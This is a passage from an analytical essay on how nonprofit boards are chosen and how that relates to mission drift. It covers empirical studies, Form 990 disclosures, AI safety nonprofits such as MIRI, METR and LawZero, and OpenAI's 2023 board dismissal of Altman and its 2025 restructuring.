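It is also unclear whether the executives caused these revisions. Most charities have self-selecting boards, so an executive usually joins because the existing directors want one. Directors who already wanted to expand might recruit an executive, rewrite the mission and raise more money as parts of the same plan. Wang and Elfenbein found no sign that the two groups' finances were diverging before the appointment. They couldn't check mission statements the same way because they had excluded every charity that revised its statement in those earlier years.

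They also examined whether donors give less when a charity changes its mission. In their model, a donor values each dollar she gives at θ − κΔ, where θ is how much good she thinks the charity does with a dollar, Δ is the distance between its mission and the one she would prefer, and κ is how much that distance bothers her. When Harbour Street moves toward concerts, Δ rises for a donor who cares about poor children, so she gives less. Δ falls for a donor who loves chamber music, so she gives more. Total donations could therefore rise or fall.

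Charities in the data that changed their mission statements did not raise less money afterwards. Tax returns don't identify donors, so researchers can't tell whether new supporters replaced disappointed ones. A board therefore can't take healthy fundraising as evidence that the charity has kept to its purpose.

### Fourteen years of mission changes

Berlan (2013), in *Taking Nonprofits at Their Word*, looked for factors that predict mission change at 152 American nonprofits that work internationally. Using almost 2,000 tax returns from 1997 to 2010, he and a colleague compared each organisation's description of its purpose with the previous year's. They found 266 changes in wording and judged that 131 altered what the organisation could do. Interviews with the organisations' leaders provided information about their boards.

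None of Berlan's five board characteristics predicted either kind of change. The characteristics were whether the board was formally constituted, whether the leader called it active, and whether it included a founder, a staff member or someone with political connections.

This is weak evidence that founders make no difference, because only 21 of the organisations had one on the board. Berlan's figures imply that a founder's presence was associated with 7% higher odds of a wording change, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% lower to 60% higher. The interviews took place only once, between 2006 and 2008, so Berlan had to assume that each board had the same characteristics for all fourteen years, although a founder might have left during that time.

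The 47 organisations with a formal membership had about 35% lower odds of changing the wording of their mission statement in a given year. Their odds of a substantive change were about 30% lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Berlan suggests that members may have to approve changes, or that managers leave the old wording alone to avoid a fight. In the second case, an organisation could drift from its mission without changing the statement. Some of these members may also have had no vote in board elections.

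Organisations that concentrated their spending on one programme made fewer substantive changes. For each additional ten percentage points of spending on the largest programme, the odds of a substantive change were 7% to 16% lower, depending on the model. This fits the idea of reserving most of Harbour Street's budget for lessons, though an organisation with a single programme may simply have had less to change.

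Berlan also reports that four of the board characteristics were associated with fewer programme changes. However, the table behind this result seems to show standard errors in place of coefficients, so the direction of the relationship is uncertain.

The year 2008 was the strongest predictor of mission change, stronger than anything Berlan recorded about boards. The odds of a wording change that year were about 4.5 times those in 1998. Berlan's better explanation is that the tax authority redesigned Form 990 that year and gave the mission a more prominent place. Many organisations probably noticed that their old descriptions were out of date and corrected them. The financial crisis is a less likely cause because the increase did not continue into 2009 or 2010.

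### Friends on the board

The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, surveyed nonprofit chief executives in 2005 and received 5,115 replies, a response rate of 41%. *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower, 2007) used the answers to examine how active boards were in eleven roles, such as overseeing finances, monitoring programmes and raising money.

Boards that valued friendship with existing directors when recruiting were less active in every role except fundraising, where it made no difference. Boards with at least one director elected by the organisation's members were more active in most roles. Both results held after Ostrower accounted for size, field, funding and difficulty recruiting directors. Harbour Street's board, which fills empty seats with friends, is the kind Ostrower warns against.

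But an active board can still stray from the nonprofit's mission. Ostrower's survey also covered each organisation only once, so it can't show whether elections make directors work harder or whether organisations with energetic supporters are more likely to hold elections. The answers came from chief executives, who may not have been candid about the people who could dismiss them.

Term limits were related to board activity in only two of the eleven roles. Boards with limits were more active in evaluating the chief executive and less active in trying to influence public policy. With eleven roles and the usual 5% standard for significance, a factor with no effect would produce at least one falsely significant result about half the time, so these two results are weak evidence. The ten negative results for friendship are much harder to attribute to chance.

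According to the survey, about 26% of boards did not evaluate at least every two years whether the organisation was achieving its mission. The true share may be higher, because chief executives have a reason to make their boards sound diligent.

### Trustees in six cities

Boards also change for reasons unrelated to the selection rule. In *Nonprofit Trusteeship in Different Contexts*, Abzug and Simonoff (2004) analysed records from 1931, 1961 and 1991 for 8,927 trustees on 289 boards in Atlanta, Boston, Cleveland, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Minneapolis–St. Paul. The records mostly cover the largest organisation of each type in each city, such as its biggest art museum or secular hospital.

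The makeup of some boards hardly changed between 1931 and 1991. Massachusetts General Hospital had twelve white trustees in both years, most of them listed in the Social Register, a directory of prominent families. The number of women rose from one to two. By contrast, the Atlanta Symphony's support organisation had 82 board members in 1991, including 26 women and nobody from the Social Register.

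Across the sample, the average board grew from about 26 members in 1931 to 46 in 1991. Women and Black trustees became much more common between 1961 and 1991, and members of the social elite became less common. Boston and Philadelphia kept more elite boards than the other cities. Abzug and Simonoff built statistical models of fourteen characteristics of boards and trustees, and the best model for each included both the city and the type of organisation.

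Comparisons of selection rules have to account for place, field and period. A self-selecting hospital board in Boston may differ from an outside-appointed family charity board in Atlanta for reasons that have little to do with the selection rule. A charity that changed its rule in 1970 would probably have had a different board by 1991 even without the change. The records also describe trustees' backgrounds, and trustees from new backgrounds may serve the original mission just as well as their predecessors did.

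### Elected and appointed trustees

Public pension funds allow a more direct comparison because some of their trustees are elected and others are political appointees or serve ex officio. State laws often fixed the mix decades ago, so the current trustees did not choose it. Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018), in *Political Representation and Governance*, studied how these boards invested in private equity (stakes in companies that are mostly not listed on a stock exchange).

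The effects were large. On a board of ten, one more official appointed by another official was associated with yearly returns 0.91 percentage points lower after fees, according to Andonov and colleagues' 2019 presentation. One more official who held the seat ex officio was associated with returns 0.52 points lower, and one more trustee elected by the plan's members with returns 0.2 to 0.4 points lower. The state officials had relatively good financial education, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the lower returns. Some of their poor investments seemed to serve political ends, and the losses were related to political donations from the finance industry.

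*The impact of public pension board of trustee composition on state bond ratings* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data for 2001 to 2014. States whose pension boards had more elected trustees had lower credit ratings, while those with more appointed and ex officio trustees had higher ones. Both results may be right, since a credit rating reflects much more than a pension fund's private equity, but the answer can depend heavily on which outcome a researcher chooses. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, also describes the wider research on pension boards as mixed.

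Investment returns are a reasonable measure of how well pension trustees perform, because the fund exists to pay pensions. Most charities have no equivalent measure. These comparisons also leave out self-selecting boards, so they can't show whether a founder should prefer a self-selecting board, but they support the earlier worry about appointers with their own interests.

### Why the rule is hard to test

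Organisations usually choose their own selection rule, and they may change it because they are already changing in other ways. For example, the American Association of Neuroscience Nurses spent about six years replacing competitive elections with a fully appointed slate, according to Associations Now's *The Advantages and Realities of a Board Election Overhaul*. Its leaders wanted a more strategic board, so any later change in the association's work might come from that ambition rather than the new rule. The same problem arises with the church colleges that left denominational control.

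Comparing self-selecting boards with outside-appointed ones can mislead, because directors who are drifting from the mission have more reason to remove outside appointers. Suppose 100 music schools all have outside appointers, and the rule has no effect on drift. Forty drift because their directors have begun to prefer concerts, and the other 60 do not. Thirty of the 40 drifting schools remove their appointers, as do 10 of the other 60. A researcher who arrived later would find drift at 30 of the 40 self-selecting schools (75%) and at 10 of the 60 schools with outside appointers (17%). The gap would wrongly suggest that outside appointment prevents drift.

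Boards may also be chosen differently in practice than their written rules suggest. The UW Center for Cooperatives (2025) surveyed 436 American cooperatives and found that most elect their boards directly but seldom hold contested elections. Rabbitt, writing for an organisation of association executives, reports that 70% of associations in one study used a nominating committee. If members can only approve the committee's list, an elected board may work much like a self-selecting one.

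Organisations that close usually disappear from the data. Suppose outside appointers make some music schools keep teaching poor children until they run out of money, while self-selecting schools survive by selling concert tickets. A survey of the survivors would miss the schools where appointers had protected the mission most stubbornly. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, if outside appointers closed schools that had drifted from their mission and gave their assets to more faithful ones. Abzug and Simonoff warn of survivorship bias in their own sample, which mostly follows organisations that were already the largest of their type in 1931.

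Mission statements are a poor measure of drift even at nonprofits that survive. Harbour Street could drift into concerts without changing its statement. If it instead adapted honestly by lending instruments, it would probably update the statement, and researchers would record a mission change. Berlan describes a nonprofit that replaced scattered one-time projects with long-term work in particular communities while its mission statement stayed the same. Coding changes by hand, as Berlan did, can separate important ones from trivial ones, but it can't detect changes that nobody wrote down.

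Large samples reduce random error, but they don't solve these problems. A biased comparison of 5,000 charities can still give a precise wrong answer. Large samples may also contain few of the events that founders fear most. If hostile groups captured one board in a thousand each year, Berlan's roughly 2,000 yearly records would include only about two captures.

### A better test

The best evidence would come from a change that boards did not choose. Suppose a state required every charity with an endowment above $5 million to let an outside body fill a third of its board seats. Researchers could compare charities just above the threshold with those just below it, before the law and for many years afterwards. Both groups would face the same economy and local fashions. If spending on the founders' purposes started at 80% of the budget in both groups, then fell to 74% above the threshold and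 65% below it, the rule would have prevented about nine percentage points of drift.

Researchers would need to group the charities by the size of their endowments before anyone proposed the law, not after, because some boards would spend or move money to stay under the limit. They would also have to keep tracking charities that closed and record where their assets went. To separate mission drift from adaptation, they could ask reviewers to read the founding documents, examine the budgets and judge the reasons for any change, without telling them how each board was chosen.

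If 30% of self-selecting boards drifted from their charities' missions and outside appointment reduced this to 20%, such a study would need about 290 charities in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The few Baptist institutions whose fate depended on court rulings in Georgia and Missouri are far too small a sample.

Researchers could start with Form 990 filings. Since 2008, each charity filing the form has had to report whether members or other people can elect or appoint its directors, whether any board decisions need those people's approval, and whether it has made significant changes to its governing documents. The answers would help identify changes to the rule for choosing directors, but researchers would still have to find out which boards had changed it unwillingly.

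A large funder could instead offer grants to new charities that agreed to accept either kind of board, then assign the kind by lottery. Wang and Elfenbein cite a randomised programme among health-care nonprofits in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where better governance improved efficiency and measured social impact. That programme did not test who should choose the board, but it shows that researchers can run experiments on nonprofit governance. An experiment on drift might have to run for fifteen years or more, as long as Harbour Street's decline took.

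## How AI safety nonprofits fill their board seats

AI safety nonprofits study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Most are less than ten years old, so few have had to hand their mission to people who never met the founders. But AI changes so quickly that they may have to rethink their work every year or two, and some assess the companies that build the most powerful systems. A poorly chosen board could therefore do damage much sooner than Harbour Street's did.

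Their websites often name the directors without explaining who chose them. Tax returns and charity registers are better evidence, though they also leave gaps.

### How to read Form 990

The IRS, the federal tax authority, asks about outside appointment and approval in Part VI of Form 990. On each return, such as the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) filed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, line 1a gives the number of voting directors at the end of the year, and line 1b gives the number who are independent. Line 7a covers whether members or others have the power to choose directors, and line 7b covers whether they have the power to approve the board's decisions. An organisation that answers yes to either question has to explain the arrangement in Schedule O, an attachment for written answers. According to its *Form 990 Part VI*, the IRS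 asks about members and their rights in order to find out where authority over an organisation lies.

If Harbour Street let the school district choose two directors and gave Lowe's niece a veto over selling the building, the school would answer yes to both 7a and 7b. If the board then abolished both powers, the school would answer no to both on its next return and yes to line 4, which covers significant changes to the governing documents. Anyone who compared the two returns could see roughly when the outsiders lost their powers.

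A no on line 7a usually means that the board chooses its own successors, because nobody else has the power to appoint them. Line 1b is easier to misread because, as the IRS explains, an organisation must use the definition of independence in the form's instructions rather than its own. Under that definition, a director is generally not independent if the organisation employs him, pays him more than $10,000 as a contractor, or does certain kinds of business with him or his family. A donor of any amount can count as independent, and so can a close friend of the founder. All the chamber-music enthusiasts on Harbour Street's board would count as independent.

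The form does not cover term limits or who can remove a director. Its information can also be out of date. MIRI's return for 2024 was signed in November 2025, by which time the board could have changed completely.

British charities have to disclose more. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission's register names a charity's trustees, and the trustees' annual report must describe how the charity recruits and appoints them. If the charity is a company, anyone can download its articles of association from Companies House, the company registry, and read who appoints trustees and for how long. The articles may let "members" elect the trustees, but the board still selects itself if the trustees are the only members, as the directors were at the Prebys Foundation.

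### Three boards

The table compares three organisations. MIRI warns the public and governments about superintelligent AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what AI systems can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. LawZero, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is developing an AI system to monitor other AI systems.

| | MIRI | METR | LawZero |
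|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit corporation, formed in Georgia in 2000 | American nonprofit corporation | Nonprofit based in Montréal |
| Directors | 5, of whom 3 are independent | Total not stated; one is Adam Gleave | 6 |
| Founders or staff on the board | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Probably Elizabeth Barnes, the founder | Yoshua Bengio |
| Who appoints directors | Probably the board | Probably the board | Not stated; probably the board |
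| Outside veto | None known | None known | None known |
| Term limits | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Date of the evidence | End of 2024 | 2024 | March 2026 |

"Probably the board" is an inference, based on the fact that most charities have self-selecting boards and that no church, university or other outside body is known to hold seats at any of the three. A "yes" on line 7a of MIRI's or METR's return would disprove it for that organisation.

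MIRI's three independent directors can outvote Yudkowsky, a co-founder who chairs the board, and Soares, MIRI's president. But the independent directors each spend about an hour a week on MIRI, so they must rely on Yudkowsky and Soares, who work there full-time, for most of what they know about it. They would also lose their majority if one of them resigned. The remaining four directors could then split two against two over a successor, which would let Yudkowsky and Soares block anyone they disliked.

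METR's board is harder to establish. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces data from the 2024 return, lists only Gleave as a director. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a page for grantmakers, lists three executives, Barnes, Emma Abele and Rajiv Dattani, as board members. Commercial databases can confuse officers with directors, so Impala's list needs checking against the return itself. If the list is right, METR's board had three executives and only one known outside director.

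LawZero named its first six directors in January 2026. They include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, a former justice of California's supreme court and a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce. Only Bengio and Valérie Pisano come from AI research. Pisano runs Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded and where LawZero began. LawZero (2026) credits a recruitment firm, a nonprofit consultancy and a law firm with supporting the search, but does not explain who will choose the next directors or how long the first will serve.

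LawZero also has a Global Advisory Council, whose first two members were former prime ministers of Sweden and New Zealand. LawZero expects the council and the board together to protect its mission. Council members are unpaid, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand, joins* (2026), and LawZero has not announced that the council can appoint directors or veto their decisions. The two former prime ministers could still embarrass the board by resigning in public, but each can do that only once, and the threat works only if the council notices a problem.

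### The same people in several places

Adam Gleave, a METR director, also runs FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. According to its page *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI works with organisations that build or shape the most advanced AI models and charges them to avoid subsidising private companies. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but Gleave may lead an organisation that earns money from companies METR assesses. This isn't evidence of bias, but METR's conflict-of-interest policy needs to cover directors' other jobs as well as METR's own income.

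LawZero's *Team* lists METR's founder and the chief executive of Transluce, another nonprofit that examines AI systems, but doesn't give either person's role at LawZero. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because few people can judge whether a test of an AI system is any good, and most of them already work for another lab, nonprofit or funder.

Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, objects that nobody has been shown to check how Bengio's various roles fit together, while accepting that each may have been properly governed. Bengio chaired an international report on AI safety that the British government commissioned. The government planned to award Mila, the institute he founded, a £720,000 contract without competition, and gave its relationship with him as the first reason. He also joined the advisory board of a funding programme that pays for a LawZero project he leads. A nonprofit's directors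 could require their founder to list every such role once a year. LawZero's board has six members, so adopting this rule would take four votes, and one of the five directors besides Bengio runs Mila.

### Steering by renewal

A funder can ask for a board seat, as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy did when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but it can often influence a nonprofit without one. Suppose a research nonprofit spends $3 million a year and one foundation provides $2.4 million of it. A foundation employee mentions informally that the next round of grants will favour testing AI systems over mathematical theory. The nonprofit's head writes a proposal about testing, hires two testers and does not replace the theorists when their contracts end. The board approves each budget because the nonprofit has the money to cover it. The foundation has changed what the nonprofit does without appointing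 a director or vetoing anything, and perhaps without meaning to.

How much this matters depends on how long the nonprofit could survive a refusal. The last column of this table shows each organisation's net assets at the end of 2024 divided by its spending that year.

| Organisation | Income in 2024 | Spending in 2024 | Net assets | Months of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1.5 million | $6.5 million | $15.2 million | 28 |
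| Redwood Research | $22,100 | $2.9 million | $6.5 million | 27 |
| METR | $13.6 million | $8.2 million | $5.4 million | 8 |

Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI systems that might act against people's interests, had almost no income in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, after receiving $10.0 million in 2023. The drop may reflect accounting, since nonprofits often count a grant for several years as income in the year the donor promises it. But a nonprofit that relies on such grants depends on a few decisions by a few people. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Redwood Research Group* records one grant of $3 million from the Good Ventures Foundation, more than Redwood spent in all of 2024.

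Donations covered only about 9% of MIRI's spending in 2024, and it paid for the rest from savings. Its board could ignore any single funder for two years, but not for ten. METR, which was new, had the smallest reserve for its size. Its net assets equalled its surplus for the year, so it began 2024 with no net assets. Having many donors protects it. METR names more than a dozen, including foundations, wealthy individuals and a British government institute. If ten donors each paid a tenth of the budget, one could leave without forcing METR to change anything important.

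Outsiders can rarely see how concentrated a nonprofit's funding is. American charities report their largest donors to the IRS, but the public copy of the return omits the names, so researchers have to look for the grants in the funders' own filings. Those filings don't always reveal the original donor. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists four grants to FAR.AI for 2025 worth $15.4 million, of which $14.4 million, or 94%, came through the National Philanthropic Trust. The trust manages accounts for donors who recommend where their money goes, often without publishing their names, so this money could have come from one person or several.

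Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, also gave FAR.AI $676,000. The foundation mostly follows the advice of Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. When one adviser influences grants to many nonprofits, a change in its views can move all of them in the same direction in the same year. Even boards with no directors in common would give little protection against this.

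A funder can also correct drift. If a donor had paid Harbour Street for each child it taught, the concerts would have cost the school money from the first year, and the directors would have had to explain themselves. A funder without a board seat may therefore have as much influence as an appointed director, but it has no legal duty to the nonprofit's purpose. A foundation can stop paying because its founder has found a new interest, whereas the school district's appointees would have to vote for what best served the music school.

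### Money and access from the companies under test

METR refuses donations from the leading AI companies and their employees. An employee who owns shares could become rich enough to fund METR for years, and would have a reason to dislike a report that frightened investors. But METR uses free credits from AI companies to run their models and needs their permission to see unreleased ones, so a company could put pressure on METR by delaying access. METR can respond by publishing that a company refused access, though it would then know less about that company's models.

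Ties through donors are harder to cut, because a rule that covers companies and their employees does not cover their shareholders. METR accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic. Both men have funded work on AI risk for years, so their investments do not show that they want gentle treatment for the company. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that a UN panel on AI also had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

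LawZero turned to governments instead, announcing C$300 million from Canada and Germany in September 2026. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that LawZero would open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian companies. Canada's AI minister said the investment would help to ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms". LawZero had earlier said that it chose to be a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from government pressure. As a nonprofit, it has no shares for Canada or Germany to buy, and no serving official was on its board in March. But its directors could still worry that publishing something awkward for the Canadian government would put future funding at risk.

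A large endowment removes most of the pressure from donors. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The institute campaigns on the risks of AI and other technologies, and its founders sit on its board. With that much money, it can operate without the support of other donors in the field. But if its directors lost sight of the mission, no funder could make them return to it by declining to renew a grant.

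### Hosts that can close a project

Some AI safety groups don't have their own board because they operate inside another organisation. In fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives donations for a project, employs its staff and usually keeps a percentage of the donations as a fee. The project's head may choose the research and raise the money, but the sponsor's board is legally responsible for both and makes the final decision if they disagree.

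Starting under another organization can be a sensible trade for a new group. FAR.AI spent most of 2022 under a sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, and incorporated that October. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, before becoming independent, according to EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. Both left while relations were good. A founder should agree on the terms of departure at the start, including who gets the name and the unspent money, because she has little bargaining power once the sponsor employs her whole team.

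Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that served as a shared sponsor for many projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One of them was 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and has sent many people into AI safety. Each project had its own name, head and supporters, but the two charities' boards had the final say.

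The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of the movement's largest sources of money, collapsed in November 2022. Nick Beckstead had run FTX's main grant programme while sitting on both Effective Ventures boards, and William MacAskill had advised the programme while sitting on the British one. Both stepped back from decisions about FTX, so the boards made those decisions without two of their best-informed members. The Charity Commission opened an inquiry, which it later closed without finding wrongdoing by the trustees. Effective Ventures paid FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount the two charities had received from FTX in 2022.

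An Effective Ventures project that had never accepted FTX money still belonged to the same legal entity as projects that had, so it faced the same creditors and regulators. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that its projects would leave and that it would wind down as a sponsor. 80,000 Hours became independent in 2025. Its new board could make worse decisions than Effective Ventures did, but 80,000 Hours is no longer exposed to legal risk from other projects' donors.

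The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it did much of the early academic work on risks from advanced AI. It was legally part of the university's Faculty of Philosophy, so it could not hire anyone or accept a grant without the university. In 2018 Open Philanthropy promised it up to £13.3 million, but in 2020 the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising. Researchers left as their contracts ended, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

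In the institute's final report, Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher there, blamed the faculty's bureaucracy but conceded that the institute's fast, informal habits had fitted badly with the university's rules. Oxford gave little public explanation, so this account comes mostly from the institute's side. Some people have linked the closure to an old racist e-mail for which Bostrom apologised in January 2023. The e-mail may have cost the institute allies, but the freeze had begun more than two years before the apology.

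Nobody took over the institute, and the faculty did not try to change its mission, but the hiring freeze harmed that mission more than gradual drift would have. The faculty exists to teach and study philosophy, and it may reasonably have thought that a large, unusual institute was more trouble than it was worth. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which started inside the institute, left Oxford in 2021 and still operates. If the institute had left too, it would have lost the university's prestige and perhaps some of its staff, but a hiring freeze would have required a vote by its own board.

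### New work under an old purpose

MIRI has changed direction more than most charities without changing its purpose. Yudkowsky and others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, hoping to build a superintelligent AI themselves. Its 2024 return still describes its purpose as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and allows MIRI to create such an intelligence, "as necessary", with humane and stable goals. But MIRI spent its entire programme budget of $5.0 million that year on public outreach and research to support AI policy. Its leaders had concluded that technical research was very unlikely to make superintelligence safe in time.

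This looks like adaptation, because a founder who knew what the original words meant was chairing the board and explained the change in public. But if MIRI's directors in 2050, none of whom had met Yudkowsky, decided to start building superintelligence again, they could quote the same sentence to justify it. A purpose this broad lets honest directors respond to events, but a mission reviewer would find almost nothing in it that a dishonest board had violated.

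METR has made a smaller change. It used to concentrate on measuring what AI agents can do, and now also studies whether they might act against people's intentions and whether anyone could detect and contain such behavior. 80,000 Hours once advised on many causes, but in 2025 it narrowed its focus to the risks of highly capable AI. A donor who cared mainly about global health might call that mission drift, while one who worried about AI might wish the change had come earlier.

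### Trusted insiders or independent outsiders?

People in the field who favour small boards of trusted insiders point first to the unusual mission. A respected banker or judge may privately think that talk of AI catastrophe is exaggerated. He would then see the nonprofit as well run but its goal as eccentric, and vote for whatever looked more normal and attracted more money. Insiders also understand new results faster, and may be safer to trust with confidential findings about an unreleased model. A self-selecting board of five committed people would be very hard for an AI company to capture.

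The argument for independent directors is that insiders have too much to lose by challenging the chief executive. They may share friends, funders and former employers with the executive, who in a small field may one day decide whether to hire them. Ostrower's survey found that American boards that recruited friends were less active in almost every role. Effective Ventures raises a practical problem too, because directors with many connections have to recuse themselves just when the organisation needs their judgement.

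Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 essay *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* that directors tend to have great power, little involvement and almost no accountability. This is a problem for boards of outsiders and boards of insiders. Outside directors cannot supervise a research group if they only read the board papers on the way to a meeting, and insiders may not try to if they already trust the group's head. LawZero's prominent directors will have limited time for supervision, since several of them have demanding work elsewhere. Bengio said AI needed both "the right individuals and reliable governance guardrails", but LawZero has so far told the public much more about the individuals than about the guardrails.

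The disagreement is partly about which mistake is more likely. A new group whose ideas few people understand is probably more at risk from a board that does not believe in the mission, so a small board of insiders makes sense. The case for insiders weakens as the group gains money and influence, because its staff become harder to challenge and more people have a reason to want control of it. By then it should be able to find directors who accept the written mission but have never worked for its head or depended on its main funder. It should recruit them while the founders are still there to explain the mission, and give them enough votes that one resignation does not return control to the staff.

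## OpenAI: from a self-selecting board to control under state conditions

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded it to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to earn a profit. The nonprofit's board still chose its own members in December 2026. By then the board controlled a company seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and two states had set conditions on how the board could use that control.

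### A small electorate

Fried and Reiter explain that under OpenAI's 2017 certificate of incorporation, the directors were the corporation's only members, so only they could elect and remove one another. Debra Turner lost her seat at the Prebys Foundation because of the same arrangement.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. But only the directors could elect his successor, so the board seems to have accepted the funder's candidate without making Open Philanthropy a designator with a lasting right to the seat. Karnofsky left in 2021, after his wife and her brother had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. The funder may have kept some influence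 after its grant ended, but only because the directors chose someone it knew.

The directors soon concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted. In 2019 they moved the work into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, and OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary directly, so a board that chose its own members, under a rule written for a small charity, now ran a business with outside investors.

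### Four votes in November 2023

OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023. Three were employees: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, the board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Three of the six outsiders, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left between March and July, and the remaining directors did not agree on replacements. That left three insiders and three outsiders: Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley.

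On 17 November the three outsiders and Sutskever dismissed Altman as chief executive and as a director. Their four votes were a majority on the six-member board but would have been one short on the earlier board of nine. Brockman lost his position as chair and resigned from the company the same day.

The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. For example, the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Musk later sued OpenAI, and former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them, Gioino reported. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May. Fear that Altman was releasing products too quickly probably contributed to the dismissal, though Fried and Reiter acknowledge that personal conflicts may have too.

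Nobody had a legal right to reverse the decision. Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no vote on the board and learned of the dismissal only minutes beforehand. But it could hire OpenAI's staff. It announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed the employees' letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive, also signed.

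Even without Sutskever, the three outsiders were a majority of the four remaining directors, so they could have kept their seats. An OpenAI executive told them it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That was a defensible reading of their legal duty, but if the employees had carried out their threat to leave, the directors would have controlled a laboratory with almost no staff.

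If Harbour Street's board dismissed the school's head and 18 of its 20 teachers threatened to follow her to a rival school owned by a concert promoter, the directors would still have the building and Edith Lowe's $6 million. They could hire new teachers and reopen. OpenAI's nonprofit had no comparable endowment and relied on Microsoft for much of its money and computing power. Although its directors had full formal power over the company, they lacked the means to run it without the people they had angered.

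### Who chose the next board

The directors gave in on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive but not, at first, as a director. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in 2024.

This was formally self-selection, because the outgoing directors approved their successors, but they negotiated the names with Altman's side while nearly all the staff were threatening to leave. In March 2024 the new board gave Altman back his board seat and added three more directors. A law firm it had hired concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

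Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board. This overstates his role in the first appointments, since D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him and the outgoing directors had to accept Taylor and Summers. But Altman's supporters had just forced a board to resign, so later directors had good reason to avoid candidates he strongly opposed.

Fried and Reiter count the episode as a second case, after Ben & Jerry's, of guardians harming both investors and their own mission. Altman kept his job, the directors most worried about safety lost theirs, and Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies. If the directors had done nothing, Altman would also have stayed, so their main loss was the chance to use their votes later, when better prepared. They could have filled the three vacancies first, or explained their evidence to senior staff before the staff chose a side.

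### The board offers to give up control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects with a public purpose named in its charter. The nonprofit would lose control of the company, become a minority shareholder, and run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Investors wanted a more conventional structure, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had apparently made some of its funding conditional on removing the profit cap.

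No selection rule could have stopped the plan to give up the nonprofit's control, because the directors chosen under that rule were the ones giving it up. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could object on behalf of the public. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations opposing its plans had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

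The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation also received a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it most of its power. The table shows who controls the main decisions under the company's charter and the signed conditions in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

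| Decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the Foundation's directors | The Foundation's directors |
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation |
| Removing the company's directors | The Foundation, or two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes, for up to a third of the board in any twelve months |
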